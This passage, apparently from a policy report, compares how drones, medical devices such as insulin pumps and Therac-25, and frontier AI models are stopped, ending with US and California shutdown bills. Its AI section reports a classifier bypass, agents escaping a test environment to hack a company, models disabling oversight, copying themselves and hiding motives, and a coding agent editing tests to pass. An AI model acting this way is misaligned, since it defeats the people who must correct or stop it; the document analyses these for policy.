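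These changes affected how the CAA assesses applications, but the legal duties changed less. The AAIB had asked the CAA to require operators whose safety systems depend on radio to submit signal surveys for review. The CAA answered that the law contained no such requirement and that its guidance advised operators to keep records. The AAIB rated this answer "Not Adequate". Onboard safety systems are still not mandatory, although operators must consider them.

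A later case suggests that the assessments still had gaps. In September 2024, after investigating an accident involving another drone, the AAIB asked the CAA to ensure that safety cases properly define any safety feature they rely on. The CAA accepted the recommendation, according to the AAIB's *UAS Malloy Aeronautics T150 Safety Recommendation Document*.

A device that triggers automatically when the link is lost would probably have prevented the Goodwood climb, but it would crash a working drone whenever the signal dropped out for too long. A crash is acceptable over a cleared field but not over a town, where flying home or landing at a prepared site is usually safer.

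### From "stay inside" to a failure rate

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is the main way operators in Europe show that a flight in the specific category is safe enough. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, wrote it. The UK scheduled its own version to take effect on 23 April 2025, according to the CAA's *AAIB investigation to Malloy Aeronautics T150 (UAS registration n/a)*.

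SORA divides the space around a flight into nested zones. The drone should normally stay in the innermost zone, the flight geography. A contingency volume surrounds it, where the crew or the aircraft tries to correct a deviation, for instance by returning home. These two zones make up the operational volume. If the drone leaves it, the crew or an automatic system ends the flight, and the drone should come down in a surrounding strip called the ground risk buffer.

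As a simple starting point, SORA makes the buffer as wide as the drone's maximum height. Suppose a drone crosses the boundary at 15 m/s and a height of 100 m. If the pilot takes two seconds to trigger termination, the drone travels 30 m before it starts to fall. Ignoring air resistance, the fall takes about 4.5 seconds (√(2 × 100 / 9.81)), and the drone travels another 68 m horizontally in that time. The total of 98 m just fits inside a 100 m buffer. At 25 m/s the total would be 163 m, so a fast drone needs a wider buffer or a quicker trigger.

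The containment requirement then specifies how reliably the drone must stay inside these zones. SORA 2.0, the version of 2019, has two levels:

- **Basic containment.** No probable failure may take the drone outside the operational volume. "Probable" means that engineers expect the failure at least once in the system's life.
- **Enhanced containment.** The probability of leaving the operational volume must be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure may take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. Software and electronics whose errors could do so directly must meet a recognised development standard.

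The enhanced level applies, for example, when there is a crowd next to the flight area. Version 2.5 replaces the two levels with low, medium and high containment, and the level required depends partly on how many people are nearby.

If 100 drones each flew four hours a day, a system that only just met the limit of one departure in 10,000 hours would let a drone out every 25 days on average. The second condition matters so much because, when a drone does leave, the termination system has to work even if the flight controller has failed. A single relay or power supply shared by the two could disable it.

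The probability is also hard to prove by flying. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per hour, a maker would need about 30,000 flight hours without a departure, which would take one drone flying eight hours a day more than ten years. Small makers therefore depend on analysis of components and failure paths, but this covers only the failures they list, and Alauda's list omitted failure of the kill switch.

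### One supervisor, many aircraft

SORA can accommodate flights far beyond the pilot's sight, but under Part 107 most American operators need an individual waiver for them. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that this is a serious limitation after disasters, when the area to be inspected may stretch for dozens of miles.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine drone flights beyond line of sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes it as a shift from a patchwork of waivers and exemptions to common rules for work such as deliveries, farming and surveying. The drones could not carry people but could weigh up to 1,320 lb (about 600 kg), according to the software company AirData. AirData also notes that the proposal places its duties on organisations instead of individual pilots.

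The proposal would replace the remote pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all the organisation's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft in the air. Neither would need an FAA pilot's licence. The aircraft would fly itself, and nobody would have to be able to steer it by hand. A coordinator could intervene with simple commands, such as to change route or land, where the aircraft's design allows them.

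This override requirement is weaker than Part 107's, under which a licensed pilot must be able to direct each aircraft. It is closer to Germany's technical supervision of driverless cars, in which a person can stop the vehicle but does not drive it. One coordinator could oversee several drones, and a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 in use. A person watching many aircraft might not notice the one in trouble.

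Pilots' groups object to another part of the proposal, which would in some circumstances give drones priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. A Part 107 pilot, by contrast, watches for other aircraft and gives way to them. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants every drone flying beyond line of sight to be able to detect and avoid other aircraft whether or not they broadcast. That seems the safer rule, since the pilot of an aircraft that does not broadcast may not see a small drone in time to yield.

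The rule is not final. The White House's regulatory office began reviewing it on 10 July 2026 and still had it on 8 December, the day after Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The published version may require more or less intervention than the proposal, and operators still need waivers or exemptions until it takes effect.

The drones in a fleet can also all lose contact with their coordinator at once. If one coordinator is overseeing twenty delivery drones and the mobile phone network they depend on fails, the coordinator can no longer command any of them. All twenty then begin their lost link plans at the same time, perhaps heading for the same landing site. Someone has to make sure before take-off that those plans do not conflict.

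## The case for judging each interruption by the harm it can do: medical devices

A drone pilot can often find an empty field where a crash would hurt nobody, but a patient on noradrenaline, a drug that keeps blood pressure up, has no such safe fallback. The body clears the drug within minutes, so if the pump delivering it stops, blood pressure can collapse before a nurse reaches the bed. If the pump keeps running too fast, blood pressure may rise enough to cause a stroke.

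Regulators of medical devices therefore expect the maker to work out what each device should do when automatic control ends, and to justify that choice for the patients who will depend on it. They do not prescribe one stop control for every device, and they have no equivalent of the stop categories for motors.

The choice is hardest for closed-loop devices, which measure the patient and adjust treatment without a clinician's command. Examples in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) include ventilators that adjust oxygen, anaesthesia machines that respond to brain activity and pumps that dose insulin. They spare staff from making constant small corrections. But clinicians who no longer make those corrections may know less about the patient when they suddenly have to take over.

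### The standard and the guidance

The main technical standard is IEC 60601-1-10, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC (2007) defines a fallback mode as the mode or state that a closed-loop system enters when its controller stops operating because of a detected fault. The definition does not specify whether treatment continues, slows or ends in that mode.

The standard exists partly because it is hard to characterise how a patient's body responds to treatment, according to its rationale, which is quoted in *IEC 60601-1-10 Scope (Physiological closed loop controllers)* on MEDTEQ's engineering blog. A robot maker can measure how far an arm travels before it stops, but a maker of anaesthesia machines has to deal with patients who react differently to the same dose, and even one patient may react differently in the morning and at night. The introduction to the current edition,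 from IEC (2020), warns that classical software validation may not be enough to keep risks acceptable under all these conditions.

The FDA guidance recommends following the standard or an equivalent method. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law. The final text added examples of devices and risks at manufacturers' request, according to *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023).

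### Entering and leaving automatic control

Under the guidance, the device should have enough information about the patient before automatic control starts (the "entrance criteria"). An anaesthesia controller, for example, might need the patient's weight and a clean brain signal. When automatic control ends, the device should give the user the information they need to manage the patient safely (the "exit criteria").

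The FDA illustrates the change of mode with a drug pump whose sensor becomes disconnected:

1. The device finds that it cannot resolve the problem itself.
2. It notifies the user and switches to "open-loop" delivery, which continues the drug at a predetermined level without feedback from the patient.
3. It shows how much drug it has given, the history of the patient's vital signs, why it switched and how to fix the problem.
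4. The user intervenes if necessary.
5. Before automatic control resumes, the device prompts the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime.

The last step matters because a nurse may have injected a dose by hand. A controller without a record of that dose would calculate from too low a total and could overdose the patient. Most override rules in other fields focus on how a machine stops and include little about what information it needs before it restarts.

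The fallback mode should not make it harder for the user to take over. If it relies on the user to respond, the maker should consider how long the user needs to react, whether they can reach the necessary settings and how much training they need. A predetermined rate may suit a stable patient for an hour, but a patient who starts to bleed needs a different rate, and the device can no longer adjust it.

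All this depends on the device detecting the fault. Electrical surgical tools can disturb the brain signal that an anaesthesia controller relies on, and pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can be less accurate when oxygen is low. A wrong reading that looks plausible triggers no fallback. The guidance therefore also recommends fixed limits on what the controller may deliver, which help even when neither the device nor the clinician has noticed anything wrong. A device that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never let oxygen fall below 21%, about its share of ordinary air. Limits on the total dose should count any drug that has been given but has not yet taken effect.

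### What clinicians must be told

The standard requires the device to make current values available to the operator, including the target, the measured variable and the controller's output. The final draft of its second amendment (IEC, 2020) also requires a means of logging them. The FDA guidance adds that users should be able to tell which mode the device is in, why the mode changed and when the device is nearing its limits. A drug pump that has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target should alert someone.

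Good automatic control can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a closed-loop device holds their blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug. The low-pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal, so the clinician would have no reason to intervene until the drug reached its limit. A nurse adjusting the drug by hand would have noticed the rising dose. The FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

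Clinicians who notice a problem may still misread it. A review of blood-pressure devices, *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, observes that a lost sensor signal, an unstable algorithm and a delayed pump command can all produce the same blood-pressure pattern. Reconnecting a sensor would fix only the first. The review counts both how well a system holds the target pressure and how safely clinicians can take over manually as part of its reliability.

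### Testing whether people can take over

Human factors tests examine whether the intended users can operate a device safely. For closed-loop devices, the guidance is concerned with several effects of automation: users may check the device less often, believe it without verification, lose track of the patient's condition or forget skills they no longer practise. (Experiments in other fields have measured some of these effects.)

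A maker normally starts with simulated use. Participants receive the same training as real users, then work through scenarios, sometimes with the actual device connected to a computer model of a patient. The tester can simulate bleeding or cut off the sensor signal without endangering anyone. The scenarios and the surveys afterwards should be designed to reveal whether participants become complacent or trust the device too much.

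Simulation has a weakness, since a nurse in a test expects something to go wrong, unlike a nurse on a tenth uneventful night shift. According to the guidance, some errors appear only in real use, and makers may need to test there. The guidance also recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur and the device enters a fallback mode.

If a device's instructions tell users to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, the maker should provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. UN Regulation 157 gives drivers the same ten seconds in every car, without similar proof. But the FDA sets no minimum success rate or maximum response time, so much depends on the reviewer.

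The training recommendations are more inventive. Trainees may need to experience a failed alarm or a lapse in their own attention during practice, so that they learn how easily either can happen.

### When an insulin pump loses its glucose readings

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use glucose. An automated system has a sensor under the skin, a pump, and a controller, which is software that uses the sensor's readings to set how much insulin the pump gives. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, while too little raises glucose and eventually leads to ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood. Pump users are especially at risk of ketoacidosis because they usually have no long-acting insulin in their bodies.

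When the FDA authorised the first such controller, Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ, it warned that lost communication between the devices could lead to either outcome, MobiHealthNews reported. The agency put Control-IQ in its moderate-risk class in December 2019. The resulting rule, 21 CFR 862.1356, appears in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) and sets "special controls" that every later controller of this type must meet.

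The special controls require the maker to show that "safe therapy is maintained" when communication is interrupted, lost or re-established, but none of them mentions a stop button. The controller must also operate safely when it receives data outside the specified limits, and it must keep a record of commands, malfunctions, alarms, acknowledgements and lost connections. A human factors study must show that intended users can use the controller safely. Under the rule, the maker proposes what safe therapy is, and the agency decides whether the evidence is good enough.

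Insulet's Omnipod 5 shows one answer. The user can choose a manual mode, which disables the algorithm, or an automated mode, as FDA (2025) describes in a clearance letter. According to a clearance summary published by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, a loss of readings in automated mode leads to the following sequence:

1. The controller stops receiving glucose readings.
2. After 20 minutes without data, it enters a limited mode, in which the user receives no more than their preprogrammed background insulin.
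3. When a valid reading arrives, full automatic control resumes.

Suppose a user's preprogrammed rate is 0.8 units an hour, and the controller has doubled it after a late dinner. The sensor then fails for six hours while the user sleeps.

| Response | Insulin in six hours | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the last automatic rate | 9.6 units | Glucose falls far too low |
| Return to the preprogrammed rate | 4.8 units | A smaller error in either direction |
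| Stop | None | High glucose, then ketoacidosis |

For an adult whose glucose falls by about 2.8 mmol/L per unit, the 4.8 extra units in the first row would lower it by roughly 13 mmol/L. Someone who started at 10 mmol/L could lose consciousness well before morning. Keeping the doubled rate for only the first 20 minutes would add about 0.27 units and lower glucose by 0.7 mmol/L. A short wait therefore does little harm, and it avoids changing modes whenever the user rolls over and briefly blocks the signal.

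A clinical trial protocol, *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, specified a similar approach. Preprogrammed insulin delivery would start within 30 minutes of losing glucose readings, to limit both underdelivery and overdelivery. But the system would suspend insulin when glucose was at or below 4.3 mmol/L or falling rapidly. It would therefore stop treatment when the readings suggested that stopping would help, and continue at a modest rate when it had no readings. Interrupting insulin is itself a dosing decision, and the FDA's *Product Classification* has a category for controllers that only suspend and resume it.

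The preprogrammed rate is still a compromise. If the readings disappear while glucose is dropping, even background insulin may be too much, and a function that suspends insulin when glucose is low cannot work without a reading. The Omnipod's limit of "no more than" the preprogrammed amount at least allows the pump to deliver less.

Unlike a stopped Level 3 car, the controller can resume without anyone's approval. This makes sense when the patient is asleep, since each hour on the cruder setting carries some risk. It is less safe if the patient injected insulin with a pen during the interruption and did not enter the dose in the controller. The FDA's hospital example covers that case by including a prompt for any treatment given in the meantime.

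### The European wording

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, is more general than the American rule for insulin controllers. For devices that contain software, it requires that after a single fault "appropriate means shall be adopted to eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the resulting risks, according to a passage quoted by the consultancy Johner Institute. Whether shutting down satisfies this clause might depend on the device.

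Other clauses in the regulation's first annex deal with particular failures. A device that supplies energy or substances must prevent or indicate any dangerous inadequacy in the amount delivered. If a patient's safety depends on a battery, the device must show the battery's state and warn when its charge becomes critically low. A device that monitors a patient must have suitable alarms for situations that could lead to death or a severe deterioration in health. These duties cover too little treatment as well as too much, while a duty to provide a stop button would not cover too little.

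The EU places closed-loop systems that largely determine a patient's treatment in its highest risk class, class III, so a notified body must assess them. The United States put insulin controllers in its middle class because of the detailed special controls. The American rule is clearer about what makers must prove about lost communication. The European text adapts more easily to new devices, but two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about the same fallback mode. Technical standards narrow the difference. The European edition of the IEC standard, adopted in Slovenia by SIST (2008), was one accepted way to meet the requirements of the directive that preceded the regulation.

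### When the pump's own alarm fails

In August 2025 Tandem announced a correction for some of its t:slim X2 insulin pumps, which can work with Control-IQ. A speaker fault could trigger a malfunction alarm, stop insulin delivery, and disconnect the pump from the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem reported 700 adverse events, 59 injuries and no deaths.

A pump that has lost its speaker may be unable to warn of a blocked tube, which is a reason not to trust it. But stopping insulin made a loud warning more necessary when the pump could no longer give one, and a sleeping user might not feel it vibrate. Continuing background insulin for a few hours might have been safer, though the pump would then have had trouble reporting a blockage. The injury count cannot settle which fallback was safer, because it does not show how many people a different one would have harmed.

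The year before, a fault made Tandem's iPhone app crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant Bluetooth communication drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than the user expected. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April 2024. The fallback mode did not help, because a pump with a flat battery cannot deliver insulin.

The alarm may also depend on a device outside the controller. Medtronic's software for predicting low glucose has no user interface, according to FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), so its alerts reach the user through a compatible pump or a phone app. A maker of such software has to show that the alert works on all of these pumps and apps.

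### Therac-25 and the key that resumed treatment

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in their 1993 paper *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

The machine could stop itself in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P, for "proceed", to resume treatment with the same settings, up to five times before the machine required a reset.

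In July 1985 a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused a few seconds into a treatment and displayed a message saying it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed. The machine paused again, and the operator kept repeating the command until the machine suspended the treatment. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

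In March 1986 a machine in Tyler, Texas, paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed an underdose. The operator pressed P, and the machine fired again at a patient the first burst had already injured. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later.

The pauses came too late to prevent the first overdose in Tyler, but they could have prevented the second. The operators were hardly reckless, because the machine interrupted treatment so often that pressing P had become routine. A therapist at another clinic recalled about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The messages were cryptic, and the display showed too little radiation when the patient had received far too much, which gave an operator who believed it a medical reason to continue.

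Unlike patients who need insulin, radiotherapy patients can usually wait for their next treatment. An easy restart therefore did little for the patient and risked a second overdose. The manufacturer eventually changed the machine so that any interruption related to the dose measurement caused a full suspension, after which the operator had to re-enter all the settings. It also added a hardware shutdown independent of the software. For this machine, judging an interruption by the harm it could do led to a stop much like the one on a factory robot.

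## The case for and against a legal duty to be able to shut down frontier AI

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stood in one room, and anyone could turn it off by cutting its power. A frontier model runs as many copies at once in several data centres, often on machines owned by another company, and thousands of customers build products on it. A shutdown law therefore has to specify who must be able to stop the model and what they must be able to switch off.

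Legislators use "kill switch" to mean either a company's duty to keep a working means of shutdown or officials' power to order the company to use it. A law can contain either without the other, and many objections to the power do not apply to the duty.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, without giving officials direct power to order a shutdown. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to describe in detail when it would carry out a "full shutdown" and be able to do so promptly. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive modifications of such models.

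A full shutdown meant stopping all of the following:

- the training of the covered model
- the covered model itself, if the developer controlled it
- every modified version that the developer controlled

Amendments limited the duty to what the developer controlled. The bill as introduced referred to all copies and derivatives on all computers in a person's custody, control or possession, including rented ones. This alarmed companies that publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, because they cannot shut down copies that other people download. The narrower wording made the duty possible to meet, but it also allowed a company to comply in full while downloaded copies kept running.

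The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. This would have given a second way to stop a model if its developer could not or would not act. Developers would have had to consider that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Later drafts of the California bill dropped a planned regulator for frontier models and assigned a board to approve regulations, but they kept the requirement for a shutdown capability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost rather than use, that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. These objections are about which models to cover, and they don't show that developers of large models shouldn't need an off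 switch.

The successor, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July its author added requirements for developers to publish a safety protocol and report incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the July draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The draft also required developers to state whether they could promptly shut down the copies they controlled, so a developer could have complied by answering no.

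By September, the bill no longer contained even this question. The California State Assembly describes a version in which developers report incidents to the state's emergency office, or alert law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), timely reports let the government monitor, assess and respond to emerging risks. But the act gives officials who receive a report no power to order a stop. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

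### How the government stopped two models in June 2026

The first government-ordered shutdown of a frontier model relied on export controls. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Perez, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public version had filters, called classifiers, that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

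Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards, so that the public model could find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

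Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, a far broader stop than the order required. An American power company using Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in its own software would have lost access too, even with no foreign national involved.

The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Perez notes that an executive order on AI signed a week earlier did not provide one, because it does not specify who may order a company to halt a deployment. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

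Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The restart was therefore conditional and supported by some evidence, though no published rule required a condition or evidence.

In the same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, though under protest. The request was based only on voluntary agreements.

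Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. That is a good argument for a statute on official orders but a weaker one for a duty to keep a shutdown capability, because Anthropic took down two models at short notice without any such duty. A company that sells access from its own servers already needs a way to cut customers off, for example when they don't pay. Anthropic lacked a finer control that could have cut off only some users.

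### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. It contains both the company's duty and the official power. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would run the scheme through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which would have 90 days after enactment to write the binding rules. Voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due after 180 days, so companies might have to build the capability before they see the government's advice on it.

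A company is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

- The AI system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices.
- The company operates that system, or a product that incorporates it.
- It makes the system available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

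CISA would have to update these definitions every year, so the numbers are only a starting point. As written, the definitions leave out a company that uses a powerful model only internally and a start-up in its first year of sales. They also seem to leave out a developer that only publishes weights for download. Lieu confirmed in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

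On the other hand, the definition could cover a software company that earns $600 million a year from a coding assistant built on another company's model. That software company can cut off its own customers but cannot shut down the model for anyone else.

Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop inference, which means running the model to produce output.
2. End users' access.
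3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS identifies as risky.
4. Shut the system down.

The ability to suspend particular accounts is the kind of finer control Anthropic needed in June, although the bill does not require companies to know their users' nationality. Ending users' access might not stop the model, because the developer's own agents could keep running on it. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it is unclear what shutting down a model involves beyond stopping inference. The term can hardly mean deleting the model, since a company under an emergency order must preserve the weights.

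*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system among the requirements. The bill's text only requires DHS to consider throttling, along with other measures, when it writes the rules. Those measures also include moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which resembles a medical device's fallback mode. A hospital that relied on the model would probably care most about that option, but DHS could leave it out.

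### Emergency orders, appeals and penalties

DHS could issue an order once it determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
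- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Unintended conduct is the only category that must have hurt someone or cost money. This makes sense if the aim is to act early, since a model that disables its own shutdown mechanism is alarming before it does any damage. But the loss-of-control category is very broad. A coding agent that is told to fix a program but instead edits the tests so the broken program passes is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If so, the company would have to report it within 15 days, and DHS would have grounds for an order. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that the order be proportionate.

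A company under an order must preserve the weights and activity records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance, for example by an audit or an on-site inspection, and report to Congress on the incident and its reasons.

The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS has five days to decide, and if it does not answer, the request fails. The order stays in force during that time, so a mistaken one could last a week before DHS has to complete its first review. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. The companies that dealt with the June directive at least learned what would satisfy the government, and a statute could guarantee companies that information.

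A company that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, the $20 million daily maximum is about 15 days' revenue from the system. For one that earns $50 billion a year from its models, it is about a seventh of one day's revenue. A very large company could afford to ignore an order for some time, though DHS could ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

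One clause could undermine the duty to keep the shutdown capability. A technical defect that results in a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A broken shutdown mechanism is presumably a technical defect, so a company could run a model without a working one for four weeks after discovering the fault and pay no penalty. The bill also does not expressly require companies to test the mechanism, though the kill switch on the Goodwood drone failed even after the crew had tested it before take-off.

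### Would the bill have covered the incidents behind it?

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the June directive and to a breach in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Under the bill, a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense because developers deliberately create test situations that might lead their models to resist shutdown, and a duty to report every case of resistance would discourage the tests. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) observes that the July breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties.

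DHS could reply that the test had legally ended, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and agents that have reached the open internet are no longer in one. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole run was a single structured test. It seems unwise to leave that argument for the first hours of an emergency. The bill could instead end the exclusion once a system affects anything outside the test.

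The bill also fits the June case poorly. Nobody has reported that Fable 5 resisted shutdown or hid anything from its developer, and nobody had shown that it caused deaths or damage. DHS could argue that a model with its safeguards bypassed was pursuing a goal Anthropic did not intend, but the exclusion would apply again if Amazon's researchers, who found the bypass, did so in a structured test.

DHS might therefore have had no grounds under the bill to issue an order in June. Some people will consider that an advantage, because the bill would require more than an unpublished national security claim. But the bill's process would apply only to the new power it creates. The bill does not restrict export controls, which have no such process, so the Commerce Department could still do what it did in June.

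### Where the other proposals stand

As of late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, which should help the bill's chances in the next Congress. Other members have also introduced kill switch bills, including S. 5417 in the Senate. On 19 November three representatives published an outline of a broader law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but the outline itself imposes no duties.

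California has returned to the idea that Governor Newsom vetoed. In September 2026 he asked a group of experts to explore how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. Their recommendations appeared on 18 November, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would examine models during training as well as after release. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

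The power to order a shutdown goes beyond SB 1047, which would have required the attorney general to ask a court. The governor's summary does not define an emergency or name the official who would give the order. The recommendations need legislation, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

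| Text | Company must be able to shut down | Officials may order a shutdown | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Yes | Only through a court | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | No | No | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Yes | In a House committee |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Yes | Yes | Awaiting a bill |

Congress could also limit what California does. In its original form, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on AI oversight, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown powers, but a state would struggle to order a shutdown in time without incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of the bill's sponsors published a plan in November that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

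The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization already provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, Perez notes. That category depends on the kind of service, whereas the American bills select models by training cost.

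Perez's survey of forty instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam found binding stop requirements in only seven. The survey includes standards and company frameworks, which usually cannot bind anyone, so not all of the other 33 reflect a legislature's decision against a duty. But even the seven with binding requirements do not fully set out how the parties should coordinate a stop or what they must preserve.

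### Why supporters want the duty in law

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The June episode suggests that these companies can already withdraw a model from customers, but that does not oblige them to remain able to do so. Under competitive pressure, a developer might give its agents more independence, or let customers run them on their own servers, without first working out how to stop them. A legal duty would require the developer to work this out before release.

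Perez offers some evidence that stops are often missing when people need them. The study used two language models from different laboratories to code 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the incidents, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents.

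The result for agents supports a duty to build the ability to shut systems down, because an official order is useless if nobody can carry it out. However, the 80% figure is not the rate at which stops fail, because a system that someone stops early may do no harm and never appear in the data. The incidents also involve many kinds of AI, and a duty limited to frontier models would have applied to only some of them.

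Another argument for the duty is that models may resist being shut down. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. This is a reason to require a shutdown capability early, while developers can still build it in and test it, but also a reason to doubt that the duty would work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that models have already tried copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling the switch. A duty that a company can meet by demonstrating a shutdown on a cooperative model would not address any of these behaviors.

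Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial case for the duty, comparing it to the brakes that let cars go fast. On this view, developers that can stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers in riskier markets. If so, careful companies don't need a law, and the duty matters mainly for those that would rather take the risk than spend the money.

Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. This support helps explain why the bill has sponsors from both parties, but voters could not judge whether the shutdown capability would work.

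### Why critics object

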